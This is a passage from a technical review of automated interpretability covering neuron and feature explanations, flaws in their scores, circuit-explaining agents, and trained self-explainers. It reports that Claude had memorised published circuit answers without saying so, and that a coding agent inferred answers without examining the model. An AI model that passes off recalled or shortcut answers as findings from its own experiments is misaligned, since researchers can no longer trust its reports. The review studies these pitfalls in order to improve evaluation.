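Simulation tests have similar weaknesses. Neuronpedia's active excerpts are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of them the activation peaks on the ninth token, so predicting a peak there every time gives an average correlation of 0.732. For 400 GPT-2 XL neurons from the OpenAI project, Chen predicted 1 for every token of the five top excerpts and 0 for everything else. This scored 0.227, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. GPT-4 could not have used this method, because it had no way to identify the top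 five excerpts. But the result means that a simulator can get a respectable score by recognising the right passages without identifying which words in them matter.

Scorers do not necessarily use this shortcut, and the Llama scorer evidently did not count marks. When Chen rebuilt the fuzzing tests so that marks followed the same pattern in both kinds of excerpt, the counting rule's accuracy fell to 0.499, but the Llama scorer's changed by only 0.001. A published gap between two Gemma autoencoders also barely changed. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have relied on a different cue, whether the central token was marked. It accepted active excerpts 24 percentage points less often when that token had no mark, although such excerpts may simply be harder.

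The study gives good reason to distrust the level of a score and much less reason to distrust rankings. Its proposed standard is that a score counts as evidence about an explanation $e$ only if

$$\text{score}(e) > S_G \quad \text{and} \quad \text{score}(\tilde{e}) \le S_G$$

where $S_G$ is the best result of any rule that ignores the explanation and $\tilde{e}$ is an explanation taken from another feature. Scorers can meet it. On excerpts cut at random positions, a commercial model called Jev simulated activations with a correlation of 0.331 from the right explanation and 0.013 from a wrong one.

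### Random networks with explainable features

Even a score that depends on the explanation may be a poor measure of what the subject model has learned. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) replaced the weights of Pythia models (70 million to 6.9 billion parameters) with random numbers. They trained sparse autoencoders on the randomized models' activations, then had Llama-3.1-70B explain the features and score the explanations by fuzzing. In many settings, the scores were close to those for the trained models.

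The likely reason is that a random network still processes the same word in a consistent way, so an autoencoder can find easily explained features for single words, such as "trainers" or "papers". When Heap and colleagues removed this consistency by giving each token new random numbers every time it appeared, scores fell almost to chance. In trained models, features also responded to a wider variety of tokens in deeper layers, as expected of more abstract concepts, but this did not happen in random models.

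The explainer sometimes gave meaningful explanations for features that had no meaning. One feature of a random network activated most strongly on "Stark", in Starkville, Tony Stark and a company called Stark Raving Solutions. Llama described the feature as responding to nouns for individuals or entities that possess or have authority over something.

This result has limits. *Towards Monosemanticity* found a clear gap between trained and random one-layer models, and Heap and colleagues found a larger gap for small Pythia models than for large ones. Paulo and colleagues tried an entirely random autoencoder on a trained model, and its features had a median fuzzing score of 0.55, compared with 0.76 for a trained autoencoder. The scores can separate regular features from irregular ones, but they often don't show whether the regularity comes from the model's training or was already in the text.

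In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) restricted the autoencoder and left the subject model unchanged. In one version, every feature direction had to stay within about 37 degrees of a random starting direction. GPT-4o-mini wrote and scored the explanations, which averaged 0.88, compared with 0.90 for an ordinary autoencoder.

An autoencoder has an encoder, which decides when a feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the feature's direction. This result is less damning than it looks because explanation scores depend on the encoder, which could still learn freely in this version. When the researchers instead fixed the encoder's weights at random values, only about 30% of features scored above 0.7, so the scores did reflect the damage.

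The intervention test by Korznikov and colleagues is more troubling because it does depend on directions. It transfers feature values from "Tokyo" to "Paris" and checks whether the model places Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French. The restricted autoencoder scored 0.73 and the ordinary one 0.72. The researchers also made artificial data from 3,200 known features. When some features were much more common than others, three of four autoencoder designs reproduced about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9% of the features. An explainer can therefore correctly describe a feature that the subject model does not use.

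### What experts found in 16,384 features

In *DECODE*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had three interpretability researchers diagnose the labels of 16,384 features from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. Each feature had explanations from Llama-3.1-70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Llama scored these explanations by fuzzing and detection, and they also received an embedding score. The experts worked separately for about two hours each and judged between 85 and 106 features by hand. A classifier extended their judgements to the rest.

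By this method, 45 to 51% of the features had good explanations. Most of the failures were features with no coherent pattern to explain, which made up 43 to 46% of all features. A better explainer would not help with those. The percentages are rough because the classifier's labels agreed poorly with a reference set of 233 features.

On that reference set, thresholds on the automatic scores classified 58% of the incoherent features as well explained and correctly identified only 10% as incoherent. The individual experts, with help from their classifiers, identified 67 to 87%. One of the researchers decided the reference labels after reading Claude Opus 4.8's reasons for its own labels, so the reference is uncertain and not independent of language models. Still, a difference this large probably reflects a real weakness in the scores.

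An expert found some errors only by comparing two features. One responded to words beginning with "sta", such as "station" and "Stanford", but not to "state", which activated a separate feature. Although each explanation was accurate for its own feature, an auditor who relied on the first would miss "state", the most obvious word it should cover.

Agreement between explainers was useful but could mislead. An expert who read the explanations before the excerpts looked for the pattern they described, and later changed three labels from faulty to well explained. Kim and colleagues attribute this to anchoring and recommend reading the excerpts first.

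### Describing what a feature makes the model do

All the explanations so far describe the text that activates a feature, which can leave out how the feature affects the model's output. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues, 2025) describes a feature that is active mainly on sentences about business and competition. A label based on those sentences would mention only those topics, but when the researchers amplified the feature, the model produced more words about war. The feature seems to be for phrases like "trade war" and "bidding war", which neither the activating sentences nor the amplified output would suggest alone.

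They tried two ways of getting at the output side. The cheaper one multiplies the feature's direction $v$ by the matrix $W_U$ that the model uses to turn its final activations into scores for the next token:

$$w = W_U \, \text{LayerNorm}(v)$$

LayerNorm is a standard rescaling step. The largest entries of $w$ correspond to the tokens the feature promotes most, and the smallest to those it suppresses. The other method fixes the feature at a high value while the model reads 32 random passages, and records which tokens' scores change most. In both cases, GPT-4o mini turns the list of tokens into a description.

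Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested descriptions of what activates a feature by having Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate it and five that should not, then checking the actual activations. To test descriptions of how a feature affects the model's output, they amplified the feature, and separately two random features, while the model continued prompts such as "I think". GPT-4o mini then had to pick which of the three sets of text matched the description, so random guessing would be right a third of the time.

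Descriptions based on inputs scored higher on the input test and lower on the output test than those based on outputs, often by wide margins. Choi and colleagues' descriptions of Llama neurons followed the same pattern and had the highest input scores. Selecting explanations by simulation score had made them better at describing inputs but not outputs. Combining both kinds of evidence usually gave the best results on both tests, but output scores still reached only about 66% for residual stream features and 45 to 50% for MLP features.

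The researchers also compared the two kinds of description by hand for 100 features whose descriptions had passed both tests. The two descriptions were similar for 41 features and had no clear relation for 13. For the rest, the output description was either more general than the input description or added a different aspect of the feature.

Output descriptions can also reveal features that the usual method misses. Researchers call a feature dead if it is never active on their text, which leaves no excerpts to explain. Gur-Arieh and colleagues took 1,850 such features from Gemma-2-2B and wrote prompts using the tokens that each one promoted or suppressed. These prompts activated 62% of the dead features in the residual stream but only 9% of those in MLP layers. Most of the successful prompts consisted of a start marker and one token.

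Paulo and colleagues found a similar feature in Gemma-2-9B. It makes the model write words about reputation, but the inputs that activate it have no simple description. Features with low fuzzing scores tended to have slightly more explainable effects on output. A low score may therefore mean that a feature is easier to explain by its effect on output than by the inputs that activate it.

Output descriptions work poorly for features that no word expresses well, such as one that tracks position in a text, and the matrix method is unreliable in early layers. The output test is only partly independent of the explainer. The subject model generates the text, so a description that is wrong about the feature's effect should fail, but GPT-4o mini both wrote the descriptions and judged whether they matched the text.

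## Research agents that experiment on neurons and circuits

A research agent is a language model that works in a loop with tools. It proposes a hypothesis, tests it by writing new text or changing an activation, and revises it based on the result. A one-shot explainer has only the excerpts a program gives it. If every excerpt contains "don't stop", it cannot determine whether "stop" alone would activate the neuron. An agent could test this with "The bus will stop here" and narrow its explanation if the neuron did not activate.

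In 2023, OpenAI had GPT-4 think of counterexamples and revise its explanations. Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues went further in 2024 with MAIA, the Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent, which let the model choose its own experiments. MAIA explained neurons in image networks, and it could generate or edit pictures to see what changed a neuron's response.

Researchers have since built similar systems for language models. In *NeuronScope* (2026), several agents divide the work of proposing hypotheses, separating a polysemantic neuron's mixed meanings, and refining the explanation against real activations. On three open models, the system's explanations predicted activations better than explanations from single-pass methods did.

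Feedback can also make an explanation worse for a human reader. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, a post on the forum LessWrong, an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 explained 50 features of Google's Gemma-2-2B. Three explanations were technically correct but impractical. One was an 89-word list of days of the week and time ranges, when 14 words about temporal information in event announcements would have been enough.

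### Goodfire's descriptions of Qwen neurons

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), at the startup Goodfire, argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that researchers gave up on neurons too early. Agents are central to their argument. They studied Alibaba's Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, meaning each layer has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them.

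To test how many of a neuron's activations matter, the researchers first switched off the weakest 92.2% of expert neuron activations each time the model processed text. The model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token, rose by only 2.9%. Neurons in this model can have strongly negative or strongly positive activations, and they had most of their influence in the top and bottom 3% of their range. An explanation that covers only strong activations may therefore cover most of what a neuron does.

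They then studied each neuron's function by tracing which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, rather than by checking whether the passages that activate it look alike. They grouped these traces into "modes", each with one computational function. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. One neuron that responds to Colorado also has a rare second mode for tornadoes, which an explainer given only the top five excerpts would probably miss.

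Agents ran experiments on the neurons and wrote descriptions in plain language. The researchers gave these to a judge model and tested them in several ways:

| Test | What the model does with the description | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Predicts whether the neuron will fire in a passage | 95% accuracy against random text |
| Simulation | Predicts activations token by token, where they are strong | Recovers 73% of the restorable damage from switching the neuron off |
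| Input synthesis | Writes text intended to activate the neuron | Stronger activations than any in a corpus of 10 billion tokens |

Random text makes the detection test easy. A description such as "US states" would probably pass for the Colorado neuron, since few random passages mention any state. Nor would 95% accuracy be enough to search for rare events. Suppose a neuron fires on one passage in 1,000 and the judge is right 95% of the time on both kinds of passage. The share of its alarms that are correct is

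$$\frac{0.95 \times 0.001}{0.95 \times 0.001 + 0.05 \times 0.999} \approx 0.019$$

so about 98% of them would be false.

The simulation test is harder to pass because it measures effects on the model's output. It resembles OpenAI's ablation score, but the results are not directly comparable because Tigges and colleagues simulated only strong activations and measured recovery as a share of what the best possible replacement could recover. For example, if switching a neuron off raised the loss by 0.010 and the best possible replacement could undo 0.008 of that, a score of 73% would mean undoing about 0.006.

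Input synthesis is impressive because the description has to work on text that nobody has collected. Success still does not show that the description is exact. Someone who believed that the Colorado neuron responded to the whole American West could easily write a passage that mentioned Colorado several times, which would activate the neuron.

All three tests compare the description with real activations, so a lenient judge cannot raise the scores. But like OpenAI's scores, the tests can miss a misunderstanding shared by the model that writes the description and the model that reads it. The likelihood of this depends on how closely the two models are related, and the paper's abstract doesn't identify the model behind the agents or the judge.

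### Cammarata's claim that networks are already legible

The paper accompanies *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October 2026 essay by Nick Cammarata, one of the paper's authors, who had started OpenAI's project on GPT-2 neurons. The essay argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and can study networks without first training autoencoders to untangle them.

Much of that evidence came from InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. Its best-known polysemantic neuron responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and almost no neuron in its last layer made sense. Cammarata now attributes this to weak tools and faults in the architecture. After the architecture was improved, with no change in the network's size or training data, 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were easy to interpret.

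This tests the superposition hypothesis. If neurons took on unrelated concepts because the network had too few neurons, a better architecture with the same number of neurons should not have separated the concepts, and smaller networks should have mixed them more. Cammarata trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes and found them all interpretable. With fewer neurons, the concepts became coarser, so that one neuron covered many kinds of car.

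The evidence for language models is more preliminary. Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron) in Qwen3-32B have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. By contrast, OpenAI's project found about 1.7% of GPT-2's neurons interpretable by its most generous measure.

Some of that difference must come from a change in what was measured. In 2023, an explanation had to predict a neuron's activations. The new estimate depends on whether a neuron's activations have a common purpose, and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. Cammarata makes the same point, calls the figure a rough indicator and warns against optimising for it.

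Whether a neuron counts as polysemantic also depends on which concepts count as related. Cammarata attributes most of the remaining polysemanticity to "recursive generalization", in which a neuron grows offshoots as the model trains. One neuron first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Another seemed to respond both to the Titanic and to unrelated text, until Cammarata noticed that the next word in the unrelated text was often "boat". These are good explanations, but a determined researcher could find a link between almost any two concepts after the fact. Watching the neuron develop during training gives some protection against this, though fixing the criteria before looking would give more.

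### Objections from other researchers

The essay drew excitement and criticism. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, reports the criticism. Chris Potts of Stanford University called the essay little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how top models work, and objected that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall outlook. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken the claims too far, and that how much combinations of neurons matter is still an open question.

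Potts and the others responded to the essay three weeks before Goodfire published its measurements. Those measurements leave open how neurons work together, which even a correct description of every neuron would not explain. Goodfire also has a commercial stake in the answer. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye*, OpenAI discussed acquiring Goodfire or working with it, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

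The most detailed reply to the measurements was *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), which repeated the sparsity test on 23 open models. The test fixed the permitted rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token. Larger models had to keep more neurons, though these made up a smaller share of their total.

| Family | Sizes compared | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
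|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270M to 27B | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6B to 14B | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1B to 7B | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2B to 8B | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

At five minutes per neuron, one person would need about 12 years to study the neurons behind a single token in the largest Gemma model, nearly as long as it would take to study every neuron in GPT-2 XL. Even if every neuron has a clear description, people will need agents or some other way to summarize the descriptions before they can use them.

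inneratom-ai also found that Goodfire's count left out the shared expert, a part of each layer that processes every token. Counting it raises the share of neurons that Goodfire's rule keeps from 7.8% to about 18%. If all the neurons are ranked together, the model needs 12%. This is still sparse, so the correction weakens the claim without overturning it.

Expert neurons may look so selective partly because the router sends each one only a narrow range of tokens. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard clustering method instead of the router, and the neurons looked almost as selective. inneratom-ai has not yet repeated this on Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

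testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, questioned the choice of text. Safety researchers want to anticipate behaviour in situations that nobody has seen, and descriptions based on ordinary text might fail there. The post proposes testing them on gibberish, on rare tokens that make models behave strangely, on prompts written to break safety training and on patterns that a model can learn only from the prompt. It also suggests asking whether an explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than simply reading the prompt does. The synthetic text is a partial answer, since it was new, but agents wrote it to fit what they already believed about the neuron.

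Shone and Dunlap (2026), two researchers at Anthropic, reached a conclusion closer to Goodfire's in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them, and found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1% of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" both when the text is about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it is about who wrote the fourth Gospel. Someone looking only at the inputs would see two unrelated topics. The automatic description of this neuron that Choi and colleagues published does not mention John.

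In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used a Claude agent or a similarity search to pick neurons for practical tasks. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search did, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. The neurons also steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. The neuron descriptions are therefore good enough to be useful, but for detection, collecting labelled examples is usually better when possible.

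### An agent that explains circuits

To explain a circuit, an agent has to say what each component contributes to a shared task. This addresses how components combine more directly than explaining single neurons does. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on MAIA, gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of a circuit that human researchers had already identified, and had it work out what each one does.

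Most of the components were attention heads. Each layer has several heads, and each head determines which earlier tokens to read from and what information to copy from them. The best-known circuit in the study handles indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", GPT-2 small predicts "Mary". Some of its heads detect that "John" occurs twice, others suppress attention to "John", and "name mover" heads copy "Mary" to the end.

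The agent began with 20 example prompts and some measurements on ten of them. It could then use three kinds of experiment:

- The logit lens converts a component's activation into predictions for the next token, as if the model stopped there.
- Activation patching replaces a component's output with its output on a different prompt and measures the effect on the answer.
- Attention patterns show which tokens a head reads from.

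In each round, the agent read the last results, wrote three to five hypotheses and chose the next experiments. It also tested how far its hypotheses generalised. For IOI, it tried verbs other than giving, sentences where both people act, and a company sending a proposal to a client. It averaged 14.2 tool calls and 4.5 rounds per component. Afterwards, Claude grouped components that seemed to do the same job.

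Haklay and colleagues compared the results with published human analyses of six circuits. Two of the circuits perform IOI, one in GPT-2 small and one in Pythia-160M. The other four choose a later year than the one in the prompt, complete acronyms, name the colour of an object, and track which box holds which item. The box-tracking circuit, in LLaMA-7B, had 64 heads. GPT-5 judged the agent's explanations by matching each one to a human explanation for the same circuit.

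The agent did fairly well but did not consistently match the experts. A one-shot version of Claude, which received a fixed set of measurements and could not run experiments, did about as well. Taken at face value, this means the experiments added nothing. The scoring was also lenient for both systems, because each circuit had only two to seven human explanations to choose from. The task about years had two, so random matching would be right half the time.

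### Why agreement with experts misleads

The experts were not always right when the agent disagreed with them, so an agent scored against their answers would lose marks for correcting their errors. An earlier study had labelled one head in Pythia a "previous-token head", meaning that it reads from the token just before. The agent's experiments did not consistently show this, and when Haklay and colleagues checked 150 ordinary texts, the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. In the box-tracking circuit, both systems found several heads whose behaviour did not consistently fit the published description.

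Agreement was also suspect because Claude had memorised at least one of the answers. When Haklay and colleagues asked it about the IOI circuit without letting it run experiments, it listed the heads by layer and number and described the function of each. GPT-5, the judge, also showed signs of prior knowledge of the circuit.

This was not apparent from the agent's reports. Claude never mentioned recognising the task, it still made mistakes, and most of its explanations avoided the published terms. In one exception, the one-shot system described a head as implementing a "name mover" pattern.

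On other tasks, Claude did not appear to have memorised the paper but could guess its findings. For example, it proposed an algorithm for tracking the contents of boxes that was similar to the published one, without running any experiments. There are few sensible ways to do this task, so a model that knows the field can name a likely one.

To see how much Claude relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues corrupted the experimental results for IOI. They mixed each result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

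$$(1 - \alpha) \cdot \text{original} + \alpha \cdot \text{shuffled}$$

With $\alpha = 0$ the results are intact, and with $\alpha = 1$ they are entirely scrambled. If Claude were reciting the paper, accuracy should have stayed the same. It fell substantially once $\alpha$ passed 0.7, so the systems did use the evidence. Below 0.7, accuracy barely changed, either because enough of the pattern survived the noise or because Claude filled the gaps from memory. This experiment does not show which.

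Using an explainer from a different developer does not solve this problem. Claude was unrelated to GPT-2, Pythia or LLaMA, and GPT-5, the judge, shares a developer with GPT-2 but not with Claude. Yet both had apparently been trained on the same research on the IOI circuit. A judge trained on the expected answer may also recognise it in a vague explanation that would mean little to someone else. Newly trained models have no published answers, so good results on famous circuits may not carry over to the models that most need auditing.

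### Swapping components that should do the same job

Haklay and colleagues proposed a test that needs neither human explanations nor a judge. If two attention heads do the same job, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's output.

For each pair of heads, they made two separate swaps. One exchanged the weights that decide where a head reads from (called KQ), and the other exchanged those that decide what it copies (OV). They measured the change in the next-token probabilities with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, JSD, which is 0 if nothing changes. The distance between heads $h_1$ and $h_2$ is

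$$\text{dist}(h_1, h_2) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\text{JSD}_{KQ}(h_1, h_2)} + \sqrt{\text{JSD}_{OV}(h_1, h_2)}\right)$$

averaged over 40 examples of the task. The silhouette score then measures whether heads are closer to their own group than to others. For one head it is

$$s = \frac{b - a}{\max(a, b)}$$

where $a$ is the head's average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. A head with $a = 0.1$ and $b = 0.3$ scores 0.67. A head that is closer to another group than to its own gets a negative score. The averages for whole circuits were much lower than in this example.

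| Circuit | Random groups | Experts | Agent (mean) | One-shot (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box tracking | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

Both systems grouped heads better than chance but usually worse than the experts. The gap was largest for box tracking, the biggest circuit. Individual runs varied a lot, and the best grouping of acronym heads scored 0.30, above the experts' 0.16. On four of the five circuits, runs with higher silhouette scores also agreed more with the experts, but there was no relationship on Pythia.

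The result of this test depends on what the subject model does after the swap, so Claude can pass by remembering a paper only if the paper was right. The test is therefore an independent check of the groups, but not of their labels. If Claude put all the name movers together and labelled them "heads that detect verbs", the score would be just as high. The test may also be too strict, because heads in different layers receive different inputs, so a swap could disrupt the model even if both heads do the same job. The experts' score of 0.02 on coloured objects could be due to a fault in their groups or in the test.

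### Circuits with known answers

Another way to avoid memorised answers is to use models with known workings but no published circuit analysis. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) did this in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* with 84 small transformers from an existing collection. Each began as a short computer program, which a compiler turned into a transformer. Further training then made the weights look more natural while keeping each step of the program in a known component.

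In one of these models, the program computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For "c, x, a", it outputs 0, 1/2 and 1/3. An MLP in the first layer detects each "x", and an attention head in the second layer combines the detections. The researchers wrote reference descriptions for 163 such components by tracing them back to the programs. They left out the collection's two IOI models in case the agents remembered the answer.

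Their agent, HyVE, observes a component, states a hypothesis about it, and tests the hypothesis with an intervention. For the "x" detector, a good test is to replace its activation on an "x" with its activation on another token, and vice versa. The model should then count as if the token had changed. If the evidence contradicts the hypothesis, HyVE tries another, up to three per component. It sees the benchmark's five component categories only at the end, so it can't use them to guess the answer.

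Khan and colleagues ran HyVE on four models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded the descriptions, and the researchers kept the lower grade to limit any bias toward a judge's own work. On a sample of 68 component descriptions, these grades agreed well with human grades. Scores run from 0 to 1 unless noted.

| Measure | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen3-Coder-30B |
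|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct category for component | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Quality of component description | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Correct description of whole task | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Soundness of planned tests (0 to 2) | 1.71 | 1.24 | 1.41 | 0.71 |

The category scores look better than they are because 72 of the 163 components belong to one category, so an agent that always chose it would score 0.44. The description scores are a better measure of whether an agent understands a component, and the best was 0.59.

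On a sample of 17 components, almost all of the three stronger models' hypotheses followed from what they had observed. Most failures came at later steps. GPT-5.4 planned the best tests, but nearly half its code failed to run, often because of mundane programming errors, and many of its hypotheses stayed unresolved. Claude's code almost always ran, but its tests were weaker. In a model that flags spam keywords, one agent hypothesized that an MLP combined information from earlier tokens. It planned to disable one neuron and look for a drop in performance, which could not show whether the MLP combined anything.

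An agent can also get the right answer without testing it. When Khan and colleagues removed the validation stage, the accuracy of task descriptions fell by only 1 to 14 percentage points. They also gave 31 of the circuits to Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with no prescribed procedure. It described the whole task correctly as often as HyVE did with the same underlying model. But it performed an intervention in only 15 cases. In four others, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the model, so those answers provide no evidence about the model's internals, even if they are correct.

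The benchmark's circuits average about two components, and their programs are tidier than anything a language model is likely to learn. Khan and colleagues therefore also tried HyVE on a ten-component circuit that Llama-3-8B uses to add three numbers. The researchers who discovered this circuit published their analysis after the reported training cutoffs of GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini, so the models were unlikely to have memorised it. Human raters judged eight of Claude's descriptions correct and two partly correct. They judged six of GPT-5.4's correct, three partly correct and one wrong.

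Gemini, which had written the best task descriptions on the benchmark, got seven of the ten components wrong. It often inferred that a component helped produce the right answer because the component's activation pointed towards that answer, but removing some of these components made little difference. Gemini had the tools to run such interventions, which can catch this kind of mistake. Ten components are too few to rank the three models.

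## Llama and Qwen models trained to explain themselves

GPT-4, the labelling pipelines and the research agents all worked from text. Model family should matter more when an explainer takes activations as input, because a close relative of the subject model already computes with similar activations.

Li and colleagues tested the privileged access hypothesis by training five models to explain the same subject model. As they word it, the hypothesis is only about which trained explainer is more accurate. In Barez and colleagues' stronger version, a model that interprets itself can reach internal variables that nobody could reliably recover by studying its behaviour. A model could satisfy only the weaker version, for example if it was more accurate because the other models received the activations in a garbled form.

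### From SelfIE to trained explainers

In 2024, the methods SelfIE and Patchscopes had models interpret activations with no extra training. SelfIE inserts a vector in place of a word and asks the model for a definition. The result depends heavily on the vector's scale. When Li and colleagues used SelfIE as a baseline, they tried five scales, up to 50 times the original, and kept the best explanation. LatentQA, also from 2024, fine-tuned a model on questions and answers about activations.

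Li and colleagues trained their explainers on features. Their main subject was Llama-3.1-8B, for which a public set of sparse autoencoders provides about 131,000 features per layer. For each training feature, they:

1. took the feature's direction $v$ and its machine-written label from Neuronpedia;
2. inserted $v$ into a prompt as if it were a word, as in "What does $v$ mean at layer 12?";
3. adjusted the explainer's weights to make it more likely to answer with the label.

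The quantity that training minimises is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\mathbb{E}_{v,\ell}\left[\log p(E \mid \Pi_\ell v, \ell)\right]$$

where $E$ is the label, $\ell$ is the layer and $p$ is the probability that the explainer assigns to the label. $\Pi_\ell$ is the linear map, or projection, for explainers that cannot use the subject's vectors as they are. Llama-3.1-70B needs one because its lists have 8,192 entries instead of 4,096. Qwen3-8B's lists also have 4,096 entries, but the same position means something different in each model, so Qwen got a projection too.

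Li and colleagues tried two projections for the 70B model. One started from random numbers. They trained the other in advance on ordinary text, so that the 8B model's converted activations came close to the 70B model's activations on the same text.

### Which models explained Llama best

The explainers, which had trained only on features, were tested on 1,550 held-out features and two unfamiliar kinds of vector. One was the full activation, meaning the whole residual-stream vector for a token of web text, which mixes many features. The other was the difference between the activations on two prompts, such as one about Paris and one about Rome.

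In the table, the scores for held-out features measure agreement with the Neuronpedia labels, as judged by GPT-4.1-mini. The other scores are simulator correlations multiplied by 100.

| Explainer of Llama-3.1-8B | Held-out features | Full activations | Differences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.2 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama-3-8B | 77.0 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
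| Qwen3-8B | 70.3 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, random projection | 63.9 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, pre-trained projection | 74.1 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, untrained (SelfIE) | 40.1 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Label of the most similar training feature | 58.5 | 38.9 | 18.5 |

On full activations, Llama-3.1-8B scored more than twice as high as Qwen3-8B and much higher than Llama-3.1-70B. Pre-training the projection raised the 70B model's score from 12.6 to 33.8, closing more than half of its gap with the 8B model. Much of the larger model's difficulty was therefore in converting the vectors rather than in describing them.

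The random projection may also have been a particularly weak baseline. Li and colleagues trained it with low-rank updates, which can change a matrix only in a limited number of directions, so much of the random starting matrix may have remained.

Qwen had no pre-trained projection, so its score of 21.1 probably understates what it could do. It came within six points of Llama on held-out features, which resemble the vectors its projection was trained on. On full activations, it did worse than both untrained Llama and copying the label of the most similar training feature. The most likely reason is that the converted activations reached Qwen in a form it could not use.

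Being the same model as the one explained did not seem to matter in itself. Llama-3-8B, the previous release, explained Llama-3.1-8B about as well as Llama-3.1-8B explained itself. On one measure, the two models' activations on the same text were 97% similar, while Qwen's similarity to Llama was 0.1%. Explanation scores generally rose with this similarity.

Li and colleagues repeated part of the experiment with Gemma-2-9B as the subject. Its chat version scored 57 for agreement with the labels, Gemma-2-9B itself scored 43, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 34. This contradicts the hypothesis as worded, because the chat version explained Gemma-2-9B better than Gemma-2-9B did. It does support a looser hypothesis, that closely related models explain the subject better than unrelated ones.

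Models closely related to the one being explained also needed fewer examples. With 1,024 labelled features per layer, or 0.8% of the training data, Llama-3.1-8B reached 89% of its final score on full activations, or about 44 points. Qwen reached 46% of its final score, or about 10 points. Because labels are expensive to produce, this is a good practical reason to start from a copy of the model being explained, whatever the source of the advantage.

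### What the labels and the simulator can show

The explainers were trained on labels that another language model wrote after reading excerpts, so they could also learn that model's mistakes. Li and colleagues examined 100 explanations that the judge had scored 0. They attributed 43.5% of these scores to vague or wrong labels, 11% to the judge, and 18% to features that activate too rarely to characterise. About 27% were the explainer's own errors. In one example of a wrong label, a feature responds to phrases like "rather than" and "not". Neuronpedia's label describes technical terms related to computation, while the trained explainer correctly described comparisons and contrasts.

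The simulator provides a partial check because it compares explanations with real activations. On held-out features, Llama's explanations scored 45.1 and the Neuronpedia labels scored 43.3, so training apparently averaged out some of the noise in the labels. But Li and colleagues had trained the simulator on Neuronpedia labels, so it may give higher scores to explanations phrased like them. Like the simulators in earlier projects, it also does not measure a direction's effect on the model's output.

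An explanation therefore counts as accurate here if it resembles a Neuronpedia label or helps this simulator predict activations. The accurate explanations also come from a fine-tuned copy of the subject model, not the subject itself. Untrained Llama scored only 40.1 on held-out features, so the results show that Llama's weights are a good starting point for training an explainer of Llama, not that Llama can already report on itself.

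### Predicting the results of interventions

Li and colleagues avoided noisy labels in two further tasks by running experiments on the subject model to find the right answers. The main subject model for these tasks was Qwen3-8B.

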